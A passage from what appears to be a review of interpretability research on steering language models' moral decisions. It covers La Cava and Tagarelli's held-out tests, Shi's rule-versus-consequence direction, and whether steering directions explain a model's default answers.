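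La Cava and Tagarelli also tested the direction on kinds of decision not used to build it. They built it from three of their four kinds (helping, fairness, honesty about property, and responsibility) and tested it on the fourth, leaving out each kind in turn. With the results combined, steering worked both ways in seven of the eight models. However, they had used all four kinds to choose which layer to edit, so the omitted kind was not entirely new. On 200 decisions from a separate dataset, Moral Stories, steering worked both ways in five models and had the reverse effect in the smallest, OLMo 2 1B. Scores on general tests fell by 0.9% on average, about as much as with random edits.

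In these decisions, self-interest conflicts with decency. A utilitarian and a Kantian would both normally return the €30. The experiment therefore shows that an internal edit can change what a model chooses, but not that it can change which moral theory the model follows.

### Whether the direction explains the default

Changing a model's answers by steering it along a direction does not show that the direction determines its unsteered answers. Sauter and Schirmer's results are ambiguous in a related way, because steering the model's sensitivity to context may have changed its general willingness to break rules. If a direction produces a model's default, activity along it should predict the model's unsteered answers, and removing it should change them. Yuan and colleagues' edit cannot test whether activity predicts unsteered answers, because it replaces the model's own projection with the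 user's target in every dilemma.

Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, asked three models with 7 or 8 billion weights whether an action was acceptable in light of either a stated rule or the action's outcomes. One direction in the models' internal activity separated the two framings and was almost unrelated to whether the action was in fact acceptable. Adding this direction to Qwen2.5 7B's activity clearly shifted the model's verdicts and raised their accuracy from 61% to 65%. But it pushed answers towards "acceptable" under both framings, so part of the effect may be that the model became more lenient.

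On neutral prompts, activity along this direction did not predict whether the model reasoned from rules or from outcomes (correlation −0.06). A simple keyword search identified the framing of newly worded questions more accurately than a predictor trained on the model's activity (75% against 59%). The direction therefore seems to reflect how a question is framed, and Shi does not claim that it is an internalised way of reasoning.

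Removing the direction had almost no selective effect on judgments. The direction may still matter, because a model may encode the same information in several places, as Shi points out. If it does, removing any one direction that normally contributes to the model's default might not change that default.
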